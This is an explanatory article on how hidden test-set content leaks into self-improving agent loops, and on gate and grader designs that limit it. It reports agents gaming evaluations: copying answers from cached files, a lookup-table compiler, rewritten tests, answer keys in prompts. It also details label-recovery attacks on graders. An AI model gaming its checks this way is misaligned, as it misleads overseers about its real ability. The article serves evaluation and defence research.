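# Indirect leaks from hidden test sets to self-improving agents

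## Hidden test sets and the ways information gets out of them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its success depends on both the model and the *configuration* engineers build around it, which includes the prompt instructions, the tools, the stored notes and the code that controls when the agent retries or stops. Many papers call the configuration a harness or a scaffold. In a self-improving agent, a language model edits the configuration instead of engineers. It reads records of failed attempts and proposes a change, and an automatic test determines whether the change stays.

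That test uses a *hidden test set*, a collection of tasks that the agent may not read or modify. Locking the files is relatively easy, but their content can still get out by other routes, sometimes through an ordinary mistake. For example, the official example agent for the airline tasks of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loaded a file of worked examples into its prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that this file contained items from the test, which the team discovered only after spending about $1,000 on runs.

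### One round of the loop

In each round, the *proposer*, a model or a person, edits the configuration. The *solver*, a fixed model running under the edited configuration, then attempts a set of *items*. An item is one test case, consisting of a task and either its reference answer or the checks that a correct result must pass. A grader scores the attempts, and a rule called the *gate* determines whether the edit is accepted. The next round starts from the edited configuration if the edit was accepted and from the previous one if it was rejected.

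Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, give an unusually explicit version. They divide their items into a hidden set and a *development set*, whose content and results the proposer may use freely. The solver runs on the development items, and the system stores a *trace* of each run, meaning the inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. It groups the failed traces by cause and passes the proposer a summary of the recurring failures. The proposer (the same model in a different role) drafts several small edits, and each edited configuration then runs on both sets. If $\Delta_{\text{dev}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{hidden}}$ are the changes in the number of items passed, the gate accepts an edit when

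$$\Delta_{\text{dev}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{hidden}} \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{dev}}, \Delta_{\text{hidden}}) > 0.$$

So an edit must raise the score on at least one set and lower it on neither. An edit that gains ten development items but loses one hidden item fails, even though the total score rises.

The gate described in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also requires evidence that the edited code ran, since an edit that never executes can pass by chance. The gate in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) keeps an edit if the development pass rate does not fall. It uses the hidden pass rate as an alarm, because an edit that raises the development rate but not the hidden rate has probably memorised something.

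Two sets are needed because a proposer can memorise the one it works from. Given a few dozen failures, it can fix them by writing rules that fit only those items. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted editing more than doubled the text that the model processed per task and reached the highest development score of the methods compared, but brought almost no gain on unfamiliar benchmarks.

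Training and test sets can share information even when they are stored in different folders. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists two ways a split can leak from the start: samples with a common source end up on both sides, or test samples are near-duplicates of training samples. The remedy is to split by family. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) puts spreadsheet tasks that share a reference workbook, a formula family or a template folder into the same set.

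### What file isolation guarantees

*EvoSkill v2* is also a good example of strict isolation. The system fixes the split before the proposer writes its first edit. The proposer works on a machine that receives only the development tasks, the solver's attempts at them and the scores. The surrounding software keeps attempts and scores from the other sets off that machine, even if the proposer tries to get around the restriction.

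This means the proposer cannot have read the hidden answers from the disk or raised the score by moving hard items out of the test. Both assurances matter because either trick would produce a run that looks successful.

But the assurance covers only files on particular machines. The tasks came from public releases, so the underlying models may have been trained on them, however the containers are arranged. Most systems also leak more information than this one. Huang and colleagues accept every edit, mainly because scores are too noisy for a reliable choice. As a side effect, the proposer never receives a decision based on hidden results. In systems that use a gate to accept or reject edits, the proposer starts the next round from the surviving configuration and can work out which of its edits were accepted.

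A return path of this kind is hard to avoid. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed edits can depend on the gate's decisions, directly or indirectly, no gate that always halts with a verdict can be right every time. It will accept some edit that is not an improvement or reject one that is. The theorem is a worst-case result and gives no failure rate, so it does not show that any particular gate is bad.

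### A hidden set of 100 items

Suppose the solver passes 70 of the 100 items in the hidden set and also succeeds on 70 percent of new tasks of the same kind, so its hidden score is accurate. An edit is useless if it leaves the success rate on new tasks at 70 percent. For simplicity, assume the development score stays constant, so the gate accepts any edit that makes the solver pass more than 70 hidden items.

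*A leak to the proposer* shapes the edit. Suppose the proposer has come across a description of three failed items, one of which depends on the cancellation fee for a particular fare. It adds three sentences to the prompt, one to settle each item. The solver now passes 73, and the gate accepts the edit. A new customer with a different fare gets no better service than before. The three extra points are *inflation*, the part of a score that comes from a leak rather than ability.

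*A leak to the solver* gives it answers during the run. The proposer may know nothing about the hidden items. Suppose it writes a sensible-looking instruction to check the working directory for earlier results before starting. The directory happens to contain an old results file with the answers to 12 of the 30 items that the solver used to fail. The count rises to 82, and the gate accepts an edit that has no benefit once the file is gone.

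These two kinds of leak need different defences. Test content that reached the proposer ends up as text in the configuration, where someone can look for it. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model scores each edited file for text copied from failed queries and their reference answers, and the system rejects the edit if the score is above a threshold. That check would probably catch the cancellation fee if the model had the hidden items to compare against. It would miss the instruction about the working directory, which contains no test content. Wahi uses a filter for that kind of edit. It rejects added text that directs the solver to read files, browse or run commands, and it fired three times in roughly fifty iterations. Wahi's solvers review documents and can do without such instructions, but a coding agent needs them, so the same filter would block much of its legitimate work.

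The gate compares two configurations, so it matters whether a leak to the solver is present in both. If the solver had been reading the old results file all along, it would score 82 both before and after the edit, and the gate would rightly reject the edit. The reported 82 would still be 12 points too high. A steady leak like this also hides real progress. If an edit would repair 10 of the original 30 failures, spread evenly among them, only about 6 of the repairs would raise the score, because 12 of the 30 already pass thanks to the file.

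### What gets out, from least to most

Leaks differ greatly in how much they reveal, and the same information can help the proposer without helping the solver.

| What gets out | In the example | Use to the proposer | Use to the solver during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 70 of 100 | Compare whole configurations | None |
| Verdict per item | Item 17 failed | Find out which edits affect which items | None |
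| Task text | Item 17 asks for the cancellation fee on a given fare | Write instructions for that case | Little, since the solver receives the text anyway |
| Reference answer | The fee is 45 euros | Put the answer in the prompt | Copy it |

A single total score is nearly harmless, but the information that scores leak accumulates over many queries. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that called the grader 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test. A grader may also return *failure reports*, its output about individual failed items, which range from the single word "fail" to a full account of the expected answer.

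Development items can be used to estimate how much the extra detail helps, since the proposer is allowed to see it there. Huang and colleagues ran three optimisers twice on the same spreadsheet benchmark, once with detailed information about the correct results and once with only pass or fail, and then counted successes in 312 attempts at unseen tasks. The solver succeeded 81 times without any edits. With their own system, it succeeded 126 times with the detail and 105 times without it. Of the two rival systems, SkillBoost also did better with the detail (101 against 85), while SkillOpt did slightly worse (102 against 107). This suggests that detail usually helps, provided the proposer can use it. The same detail about hidden items would also raise scores, but some of the increase would be inflation.

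The steps near the top of the scale matter most for the solver. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades what an agent can find on the web: a link that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, then material about the question that narrows the search, then a page with the question and its answer. The middle grade is a reason to say "little" rather than "none" in the table's third row, because the solver already has the wording of the task but not other people's discussion of it.

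### The carriers

A *channel* is any route by which information about hidden items reaches the proposer or the solver. The channels that matter here use six kinds of carrier.

The **grader** is the most direct route, because it has to handle the answers and its output goes back into the loop. **Stored records** come next, because a trace of a hidden attempt contains the task text and often the grader's response as well. Developers have a reason to let the proposer read traces. In experiments that Shah and Kathrotia review, search stalled near the starting score when the optimiser received only scores or short summaries, and did better with a searchable folder of raw traces. This is a good reason to share development traces, but doing so causes a leak if hidden traces are in the same folder.

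**Shared services** are caches, working directories and other facilities that persist between runs. Wahi found solvers opening cached result files from earlier evaluations and copying the expected answers. The **web** can supply a test item, its source or its answer while the solver is working on it, which is called *search-time contamination*. **Model weights** carry test items that were in the training data, which is called *training contamination*. This can affect both the solver and the proposer, since the proposer is usually a language model too. Finally, **people** can pass on test items. A developer who has looked at a failed hidden item may write a rule about it, or paste it into the prompt as a *few-shot example*, a worked example that shows the model what to do.

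Published classifications mostly sort leaks by when the information reaches the system. *Glasseek* (2026), which concerns web-research agents, separates external leakage through retrieval from internal leakage through memorised training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish four types of leak that occur through training and one that occurs during the run, and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of the five. These schemes cover a single system under test. An improvement loop also has a proposer that must be shielded from test information, and a channel closed to one of the two may be open to the other.

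Few people can show that a leak channel is closed. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups for three channels each: exposure in training, retrieval during the evaluation, and leakage through the test software or the agent's own prompts and examples. They rated none of the 27 combinations closed. Because they required complete negative evidence for "closed" and counted missing evidence as "unknown", this result does not estimate how often leaks happen. They confirmed actual incidents in four of the nine set-ups, all involving the software, prompts or examples.

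### Where the subject stops

Indirect leaks exclude two related problems. The first is direct access, where an agent opens the test files or breaks out of its container to reach them. In an indirect leak, the agent doesn't open the test files but receives a copy, a trace or a description of their content.

The other is gaming the grader. Angulo and colleagues call a case contamination if the system learns something about the correct answer, and grader gaming if the answer stays the same and only the scorer's treatment of it changes. Grader gaming occurred in an earlier version of *EvoSkill v2*. Its grader compared the values stored beside spreadsheet formulas without recalculating them, and the proposer instructed the solver to repair the formula text and never recalculate. The score could rise without any hidden answer leaking, and the fix was a better grader.

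A less clear-cut case is a private test written from published material, such as medical questions based on case reports. A model may have trained on the reports without seeing the questions. Angulo and colleagues count this as a separate type of contamination. It differs from training contamination in the narrower sense, where the training data contains the test items themselves, and keeping the test files private does not prevent it.

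## What repeated scores reveal

Even a score with no other feedback reveals some information about the hidden items, because it depends on them. The leak grows when an agent requests many scores and uses the earlier ones to choose each new edit, a practice known as *adaptive reuse* of a test set.

### How much one response can carry

If a grader can return $N$ different responses, one response carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For the hidden set of 100 items, "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most 1 bit. A total score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. A verdict for every item carries up to 100 bits. Text has no practical limit. A failure report of 200 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry more than 3,000 bits.

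Real responses usually carry less information than the maximum. A proposer that already expects a score near 70 learns only about 4 bits from the exact figure, which does not show which 30 items failed. Comparing scores helps narrow down which items passed or failed. Suppose an edit changes only how the solver handles refunds, and the total falls from 70 to 68. If nothing else changed, the hidden set must contain at least two refund requests that the solver used to pass.

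*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the number of bits matters. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, it can lead the proposer to at most $2^b$ different next edits. The chance that the next edit gets a misleading score is then at most $2^b$ times the chance for an edit written without feedback, so in the worst case each additional bit doubles the risk.

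### The best of twenty useless edits

Inflation can arise even if the proposer never sees a score. Suppose it writes 20 edits in one batch, all of them useless, so the solver's true pass rate stays at 70 percent. On 100 items, each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. The gate keeps the edit with the highest score. If the 20 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of them lies on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, and $1.87 \times 4.6 \approx 8.6$. So the winner will score between 78 and 79 on average, but it will still pass only 70 percent of new tasks. Nobody has learned what any item contains. The gate has picked the configuration that happened to be luckiest on these 100 items.

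Independence exaggerates the effect. The 20 configurations use the same model and attempt the same items, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and luck that all of them share cannot help one of them win. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

| Useless edits tried | Excess of the best, $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
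|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 points | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Developers can estimate the correlation from the verdicts. If two configurations with a 70 percent pass rate disagree on 10 of the 100 items, the correlation between their scores is about 0.76, and the excess for 20 edits falls to roughly 4 points. That is still larger than many of the gains reported in papers on self-improving agents. Quadrupling the hidden set to 400 items would only halve every figure in the table.

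A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the gate stores 79 as the score to beat, it will usually reject a change that raises the true rate to 75 percent.

### Recovering answers on purpose

Selection only picks among the results that chance provides. A proposer that combines results can go further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no skill at the task. It works on items with yes-or-no answers:

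1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that scores below 50 percent.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.

A list that scores above 50 percent beats chance by a small amount, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ items. The majority vote multiplies this advantage by about $\sqrt{k}$, so the final list beats chance by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 items and 100 random lists, the vote gets roughly 70 answers right, while the best single list would get 62 or 63.

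Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. That score improved steadily with the number of submissions, but on the other 8,000 labels the final list of predictions did no better than chance.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the hidden set because the checks against that set had favored attributes that matched its labels by chance, and the classifier combined many of these small chance correlations.

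Agent loops are rarely as exposed as the yes-or-no case. The random-guess attack works only if the proposer controls the solver's answer to each item, and random attempts at a coding task would all fail. A milder version can occur if the proposer merges every edit that happened to score above the baseline.

A more precise score can reveal the answers themselves. *Log-loss*, a common score for probabilistic predictions, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the contestant gave to the correct class. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two items and three classes. The contestant assigns the first two classes probabilities of $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-1}$ for the first item, $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-4}$ for the second, and the remainder to the third class. If the grader reports a loss of exactly 3, the two items must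 contribute 6 in total, which is possible only if the first contributes 2 and the second 4. The first item therefore belongs to class one and the second to class two.

Whitehill used this method in a 2017 cervical-cancer screening contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. In each round, Whitehill submitted specially chosen probabilities for a few items and equal probabilities for the other unknown items, whose contribution to the loss was easy to subtract. A computer then searched all possible labellings of the few items for the one that matched the score. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had recovered all 512 labels without training a classifier. The entry had a loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth among 848 contestants, but it fell to 225th in the final ranking, which used a larger test set.

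Numerical precision limited the batches to six items. Six items with three classes have 729 possible labellings, and each must produce a distinguishable loss. With seven items, Whitehill could not find probabilities that kept the losses far enough apart.

In the six-item rounds, each score revealed about 9.5 bits, only slightly more than the 9.0 bits that a plain count of correct answers over 512 items could reveal. The attack was so efficient mainly because the contestant controlled how much each item contributed to the score. This is a reason for an improvement loop to return a count of passes, preferably rounded, rather than a partial-credit average with many decimal places.

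### Graders that reveal less

Limiting the number of submissions is the obvious defence, but it also limits honest work. Two designs from 2015 instead restrict what the grader returns.

Dwork and colleagues call theirs a *reusable holdout*. An algorithm named Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the hidden set, and handles each request as follows:

1. Compute the average score on the development set and on the hidden set.
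2. If the two differ by less than a threshold $T$, slightly randomised, return the development score. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. Otherwise, return the hidden score with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The guarantee covers $m$ requests, a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value until the budget runs out, provided that the number of hidden items is at least of order

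$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\left(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\right)}\right\}.$$

The guarantee depends only on the logarithm of the number of requests, so the analyst can make very many of them as long as few reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

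The drawback is a loss of detail. For most edits, the proposer gets back a development score it already had, so it cannot see differences smaller than the threshold. When an edit overfits, the proposer gets a noisy score, and after too many of these the grader shuts down.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It remembers the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a margin $\eta$, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. If not, it returns the old best score again. With a suitable margin and with high probability, the displayed score stays within an amount of order

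$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true score of the best submission, however the contestant chooses the $k$ submissions. The attack with random guesses gains little here, because each success raises the bar for the next random list.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the results. This version compares the two configurations item by item, computes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences and requires an improvement of more than $s/\sqrt{n}$. On 100 items, an edit that fixes three failures and breaks nothing gains 3 points and passes, because the required margin is 1.7. An edit that fixes six failures but breaks four other items gains 2 points and fails, because the required margin is 3.2, although the edit may well be a real improvement.

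The Ladder's drawback is that it doesn't reward small gains, and the proposer cannot tell a near miss from a very bad result. This mattered little in a replay of 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest. The Ladder's rankings differed from Kaggle's only in a few neighbouring places, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An improvement loop would probably have the same problem if it ran parallel branches that each kept their own best score but shared one hidden set.

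None of these guarantees is much use for a hidden set of 100 items. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, answering 20 requests to within 10 points at 95 percent confidence would take more than a million items, even with a budget of one. Their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For the Ladder, the expression above comes to about 0.4 for 20 submissions and 100 items, before multiplying by any constant. A small hidden set can still give useful results, but protecting it requires limiting the number of checks and running a fresh test at the end.

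### From Kaggle contests to research agents

The worst case requires an adversary or an unlucky procedure, and the effects in ordinary practice have been much milder. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues. In these competitions, contestants see their scores on one part of the test set, and the final ranking depends on another. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that these visible scores predicted the final order very well, even with thousands of teams submitting repeatedly.

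That result concerns people who trained classifiers, often with large test sets. Results for automated search are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines programs that adjust a model's training settings according to a validation score. About 40 percent of the runs showed some overfitting from this process. Averaging over repeated splits of the data reduced this overfitting considerably compared with using a single hidden set.

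Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test on language-model agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus, wrote and revised training code for eight datasets for tasks including image classification and language modelling. Depending on the condition, the agent received either the full validation score after each attempt or a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best one so far. Agents given the single bit did as well as or better than those given the full score.

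This is encouraging for gate designers because the proposer may need very little information from the hidden set. One-bit feedback also allows a tighter guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the reported accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95 percent confidence that all the bounds hold at once. For 100 examples, 20 attempts and three improvements, the same formula gives a margin of 22 points at the third improvement.

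Bertran and colleagues also tested an explanation for why overfitting is rare. A second model compressed a successful agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent largely reproduced the result from this prompt and the training data alone. A strategy this short can contain little information specific to individual validation examples. It consists mostly of standard choices, such as the type of network and the batch size, which the fresh agent can already implement.

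The agents overfit when they were given the validation data itself and told to put maximising the score above everything else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10 percent better than their result on untouched data. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt. The overfitting required direct access to the data, so it does not show what would have happened if the agents had seen only scores.

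The good results also came from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. A benchmark for agents often has a hundred items or fewer, and an edit to a prompt can contain far more than 32 tokens. Some agents also search in a way that makes selection by score unreliable, like the one that called its grader 128 times.

### Regimes and RSEA

Two systems from June 2026 are built around a hidden gate, but they differ in what they do after the last edit.

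*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent for LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each run uses 50 development questions and 100 hidden ones. The proposer uses the development failures to write a repair, usually a few instructions added to the prompt. Only repairs that pass a test on the development questions reach the hidden set. The gate then scores the agent on the hidden set with and without the repair, and accepts the repair if the score does not fall.

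Over five runs, the proposer wrote 44 repairs. The gate checked 16 of them against the hidden questions, accepting 14 and rejecting 2. The runs used 1, 3, 1, 4 and 7 checks. This is modest use of the hidden questions, and two rejections leave little room for selecting lucky results. Four runs gained between 5 and 10 points, and the other gained 1.

But Nakajima measured those gains on the same 100 questions that the gate had used. Regimes kept no further untouched set, though the paper proposes one as future work. This probably matters little for the two runs with a single check. It matters more for the run with the largest gain, where the gate used the same questions four times and each repair built on those that had already passed. Nakajima notes that the significance test for that run does not adjust for this sequence.

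In the run with seven checks, a permissive gate accepted five prompt repairs, which changed the hidden score by 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, each relative to the agent without that repair. These changes cannot be added together, partly because later repairs reworked questions that earlier ones had already addressed, and the final agent scored 1 point above the starting agent. Scores from repeated runs of the unedited agent vary by roughly 2 to 4 points, so a gate that accepts any change of zero or more will let many useless edits through. Nakajima suggests a threshold of about 2 points and a rule that stops the loop once gains level off. The paper rightly reports the final 1-point gain, because choosing the 9-point peak would have inflated the result.

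*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system that gives a fixed model a page of evolving advice made up of a strategy, a list of skills and a collection of procedures. In each generation, the model studies its attempts at development tasks and rewrites all three parts, and the system scores the new version on a hidden set. A version that does at least as well as the current one becomes the starting point for the next generation, but it replaces the stored best only if it scores strictly higher. The search therefore uses the hidden set in every generation, as well as once at the start to score the agent without advice. When the search ends, only the stored best version runs on a third, untouched set of tasks.

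The retail tasks of TAU-bench show the value of this last step most clearly. Without the third set, the paper would have reported a large improvement, because the best hidden score rose from 20 to 36 percent during the search. On the third set's 60 untouched tasks, the agent succeeded 40.0 percent of the time with the evolved advice and 41.7 percent without any advice. The two sets differ in difficulty, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the 16-point gain did not carry over. Selection on the small hidden set probably explains at least part of the gain.

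Nguyen and colleagues also ran a trial without the hidden set on ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks, and selected versions by their development score. The selected version passed 100 percent of the development tasks but only 66.7 percent of the untouched ones. With the hidden gate, the agent passed 67.3 percent of the untouched tasks, and without any advice it passed 63.6 percent. The gate hardly improved the agent in this trial, but it prevented a misleading perfect score.

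Under the strict rule, the chosen version never scores worse on the hidden set than the agent without advice, because the search returns an empty page if nothing beats the starting score. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the chosen version is never worse, but the guarantee does not extend to new tasks, because a useless version can beat the starting score by luck. They acknowledge this limit for small hidden sets.

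## Failure messages that contain test content

A score shows how many hidden items the solver failed. A failure report on one of those items can also contain the task, the expected answer and the reason for the verdict. A proposer that receives such a report can learn the answer from one evaluation, without comparing scores over many rounds.

### From an item number to a quoted answer

Suppose the solver answers 60 euros on item 17, the cancellation-fee question whose reference answer is 45. The report on this failure could take any of these forms:

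| Form | Example | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with identifier | Item 17: fail | Which item failed |
| Error category | Item 17: wrong amount | The kind of mistake |
| Assertion | Item 17: expected 45, got 60 | The answer |
| Stack trace | Error at `assert fee("Basic", days=3) == 45` | The input and the answer |
| Judge's explanation | A Basic fare cancelled three days ahead costs 45 euros, but the agent charged 60 | The input, the answer and often the rule behind it |

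Programming contests use the first form. In one condition of *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of code judging, the agent receives a single line from an online judge, a server that runs submitted programs on tests. The line contains the verdict, the test case number and a score out of 100.

A failure message that identifies a test only by number reveals little, but many test suites use descriptive names, and a name such as `refund_refused_after_24_hours` reveals a rule. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines coding agents that handle a series of requests in one repository. Two models scored 4 to 5 points higher on later requests, whose new tests stayed hidden, when they could see the tests from earlier requests. The visible tests revealed names and conventions that the later tests relied on, but they also helped the agents avoid breaking existing features, so leakage explains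 only part of the gain. Shah and Kathrotia removed hidden test names from the traces that their proposers read.

An *assertion* is a line of test code that compares a result with its expected value, and test software often prints both when they differ. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses a typical report format for programming tasks. When an answer is wrong, the report shows up to two failed cases, each with the input, the program's output and the expected output. The system picks the shortest cases and cuts the report off at 2,000 characters. These limits save space but do little to protect the tests, since short cases are the easiest to copy. The private tests are protected because they run offline and the reports cover only public tests.

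A *stack trace* lists the function calls that were active when a program crashed. It can disclose test content even if the grader never prints an expected value. Error messages often quote the value that caused the problem. If the solver's program produces such a message and the grader returns it unchanged, the message reveals the hidden input. A proposer could also cause this leak deliberately by writing code that raises an error containing its input.

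Free-form answers often need a model judge, which compares them with a reference answer or a *rubric*, a list of scoring criteria. The judge has this material in its prompt, so its explanation can quote or paraphrase it. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) has a teacher model comment on a student model's work, and varies whether the teacher sees no reference, the final answer or the full solution. To check for leaks, another model reads the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and judges whether the reply made the problem trivial. This check can catch paraphrases, but it depends on the auditing model's judgement.

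### Thirty failures, thirty lines

Suppose that, in the running example, the grader returns the expected answer for each of the 30 hidden items the solver fails. The proposer adds 30 lines to the prompt, each giving the answer to one question. If the solver matches every question to its line, the hidden score rises to 100 percent. New customers ask different questions, so the success rate on new tasks stays at 70 percent, and the 30-point gain in the hidden score is all inflation.

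A gate that rejects any edit that lowers either score will accept this edit and then block its removal, because deleting the 30 lines would lose 30 points. If the gate requires a strictly higher hidden score, it will also reject every later improvement, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

Returning fewer reports only slows the leak. If the grader shows two failures per round and the proposer fixes both, the next round shows two more, and the proposer has all 30 answers after 15 rounds. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, observed a similar effect on development items. Their proposer saw only the first four failures each round, but as it fixed them, new ones appeared, and over a run the proposer saw 46 to 86 percent of the set.

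The example makes two pessimistic assumptions: that the solver uses every line it receives, and that the answers have no value for new tasks.

### Lookup tables in practice

Shah and Kathrotia warn that automated search can produce lookup-table programs that pass every visible check and fail completely on unseen inputs. They cite *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding new requirements.

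One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of its input and looked up the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program selected by visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

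This shows that a proposer can build such a table and that selection can favour it over real work. But the agent was allowed to see the tests, and it got the answers by running a compiler, so the answers did not leak through failure reports. Zhao and colleagues also found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, although it contained no stored answers.

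*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether feedback encourages shortcuts of this kind. The study altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the exact test input and returned the expected value. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed ones, raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised the cheating rate on the altered tasks from 33 to 38 percent. The agents could also read the test files, so the failure messages were not their only source of expected values.

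Prompt optimisers can also copy answers. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studied GEPA, a program that uses a language model to read traces and written feedback and then revise a prompt. The agent researched questions and wrote reports with citations. GEPA lengthened the agent's two prompts from about 1,070 to 3,610 words, and nearly half of the winning text was an answer key to training questions.

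Lumer and colleagues scored the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same source articles. The memorised content did not increase the reward, even on the questions it answered. The agent may already have been finding those answers by searching, and most of the reward depended on the quality of its citations.

The winning prompt raised reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 questions about unrelated topics. On the 24 validation questions that GEPA had used to choose it, reward rose more, from 0.672 to 0.874. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference between these gains to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. An answer key in a prompt is therefore evidence that content leaked, but it can't be used to measure how much the leak raised the score.

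### What the experiments on detail measure

A detailed failure report can help the proposer find a general fault, which improves performance on new tasks. It can also supply answers that help only on the items it describes. Separating these effects requires scores on both the described items and new ones.

Several experiments, including the spreadsheet experiment by Huang and colleagues, show that detailed reports on development items help on new items. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of presenting evidence to a proposer on five datasets. Showing it only failures raised test accuracy by 8.0 points on average, compared with 1.4 points when it saw no examples. On two of the datasets, the gains were noticeably larger on calibration items than on test items, though Zhou and Cheng caution that this gap does not measure overfitting directly.

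Lumer and colleagues varied the judge's feedback and kept the training questions fixed. Their standard feedback scored each aspect of the citations separately and included the judge's reasons for the weakest ones. When they replaced it with a single number, the optimised prompts did worse than the original prompt on unrelated topics. They ran only two optimisations with each version of the feedback, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In an exploratory test in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found that fewer answers changed between prompt versions with feedback on individual items, but test accuracy did not improve.

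Other studies report large gains on the tasks that received the feedback. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), one of the weaker models solved 4 of 15 tasks without feedback, 8 with pass-or-fail results and 10 with full feedback. A much stronger model went from 13 to 14. Without separate test tasks, these counts cannot show whether the agents learned anything they could use on other tasks.

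Part of such a gain may come from trying again. *Trace2Eval* (2026) controls for this by giving coding agents a second attempt with only the original request. That attempt improved the average score in every configuration, and feedback from the rubric improved it further.

None of these experiments isolates the inflation caused by test content in failure reports. Yang and Shi come closest, with two conditions in which a model summarises all the failures. The summaries differ only in whether each example includes its input and full expected answer. But their main outcome is accuracy on separate held-out items, which measures real improvement. Measuring inflation would also require comparing gains on the items in the reports with gains on new items.

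### The case for detailed messages

Failure messages are detailed because people and agents need the details for debugging. *ImpossibleBench* provides evidence that removing information has a downside, since hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

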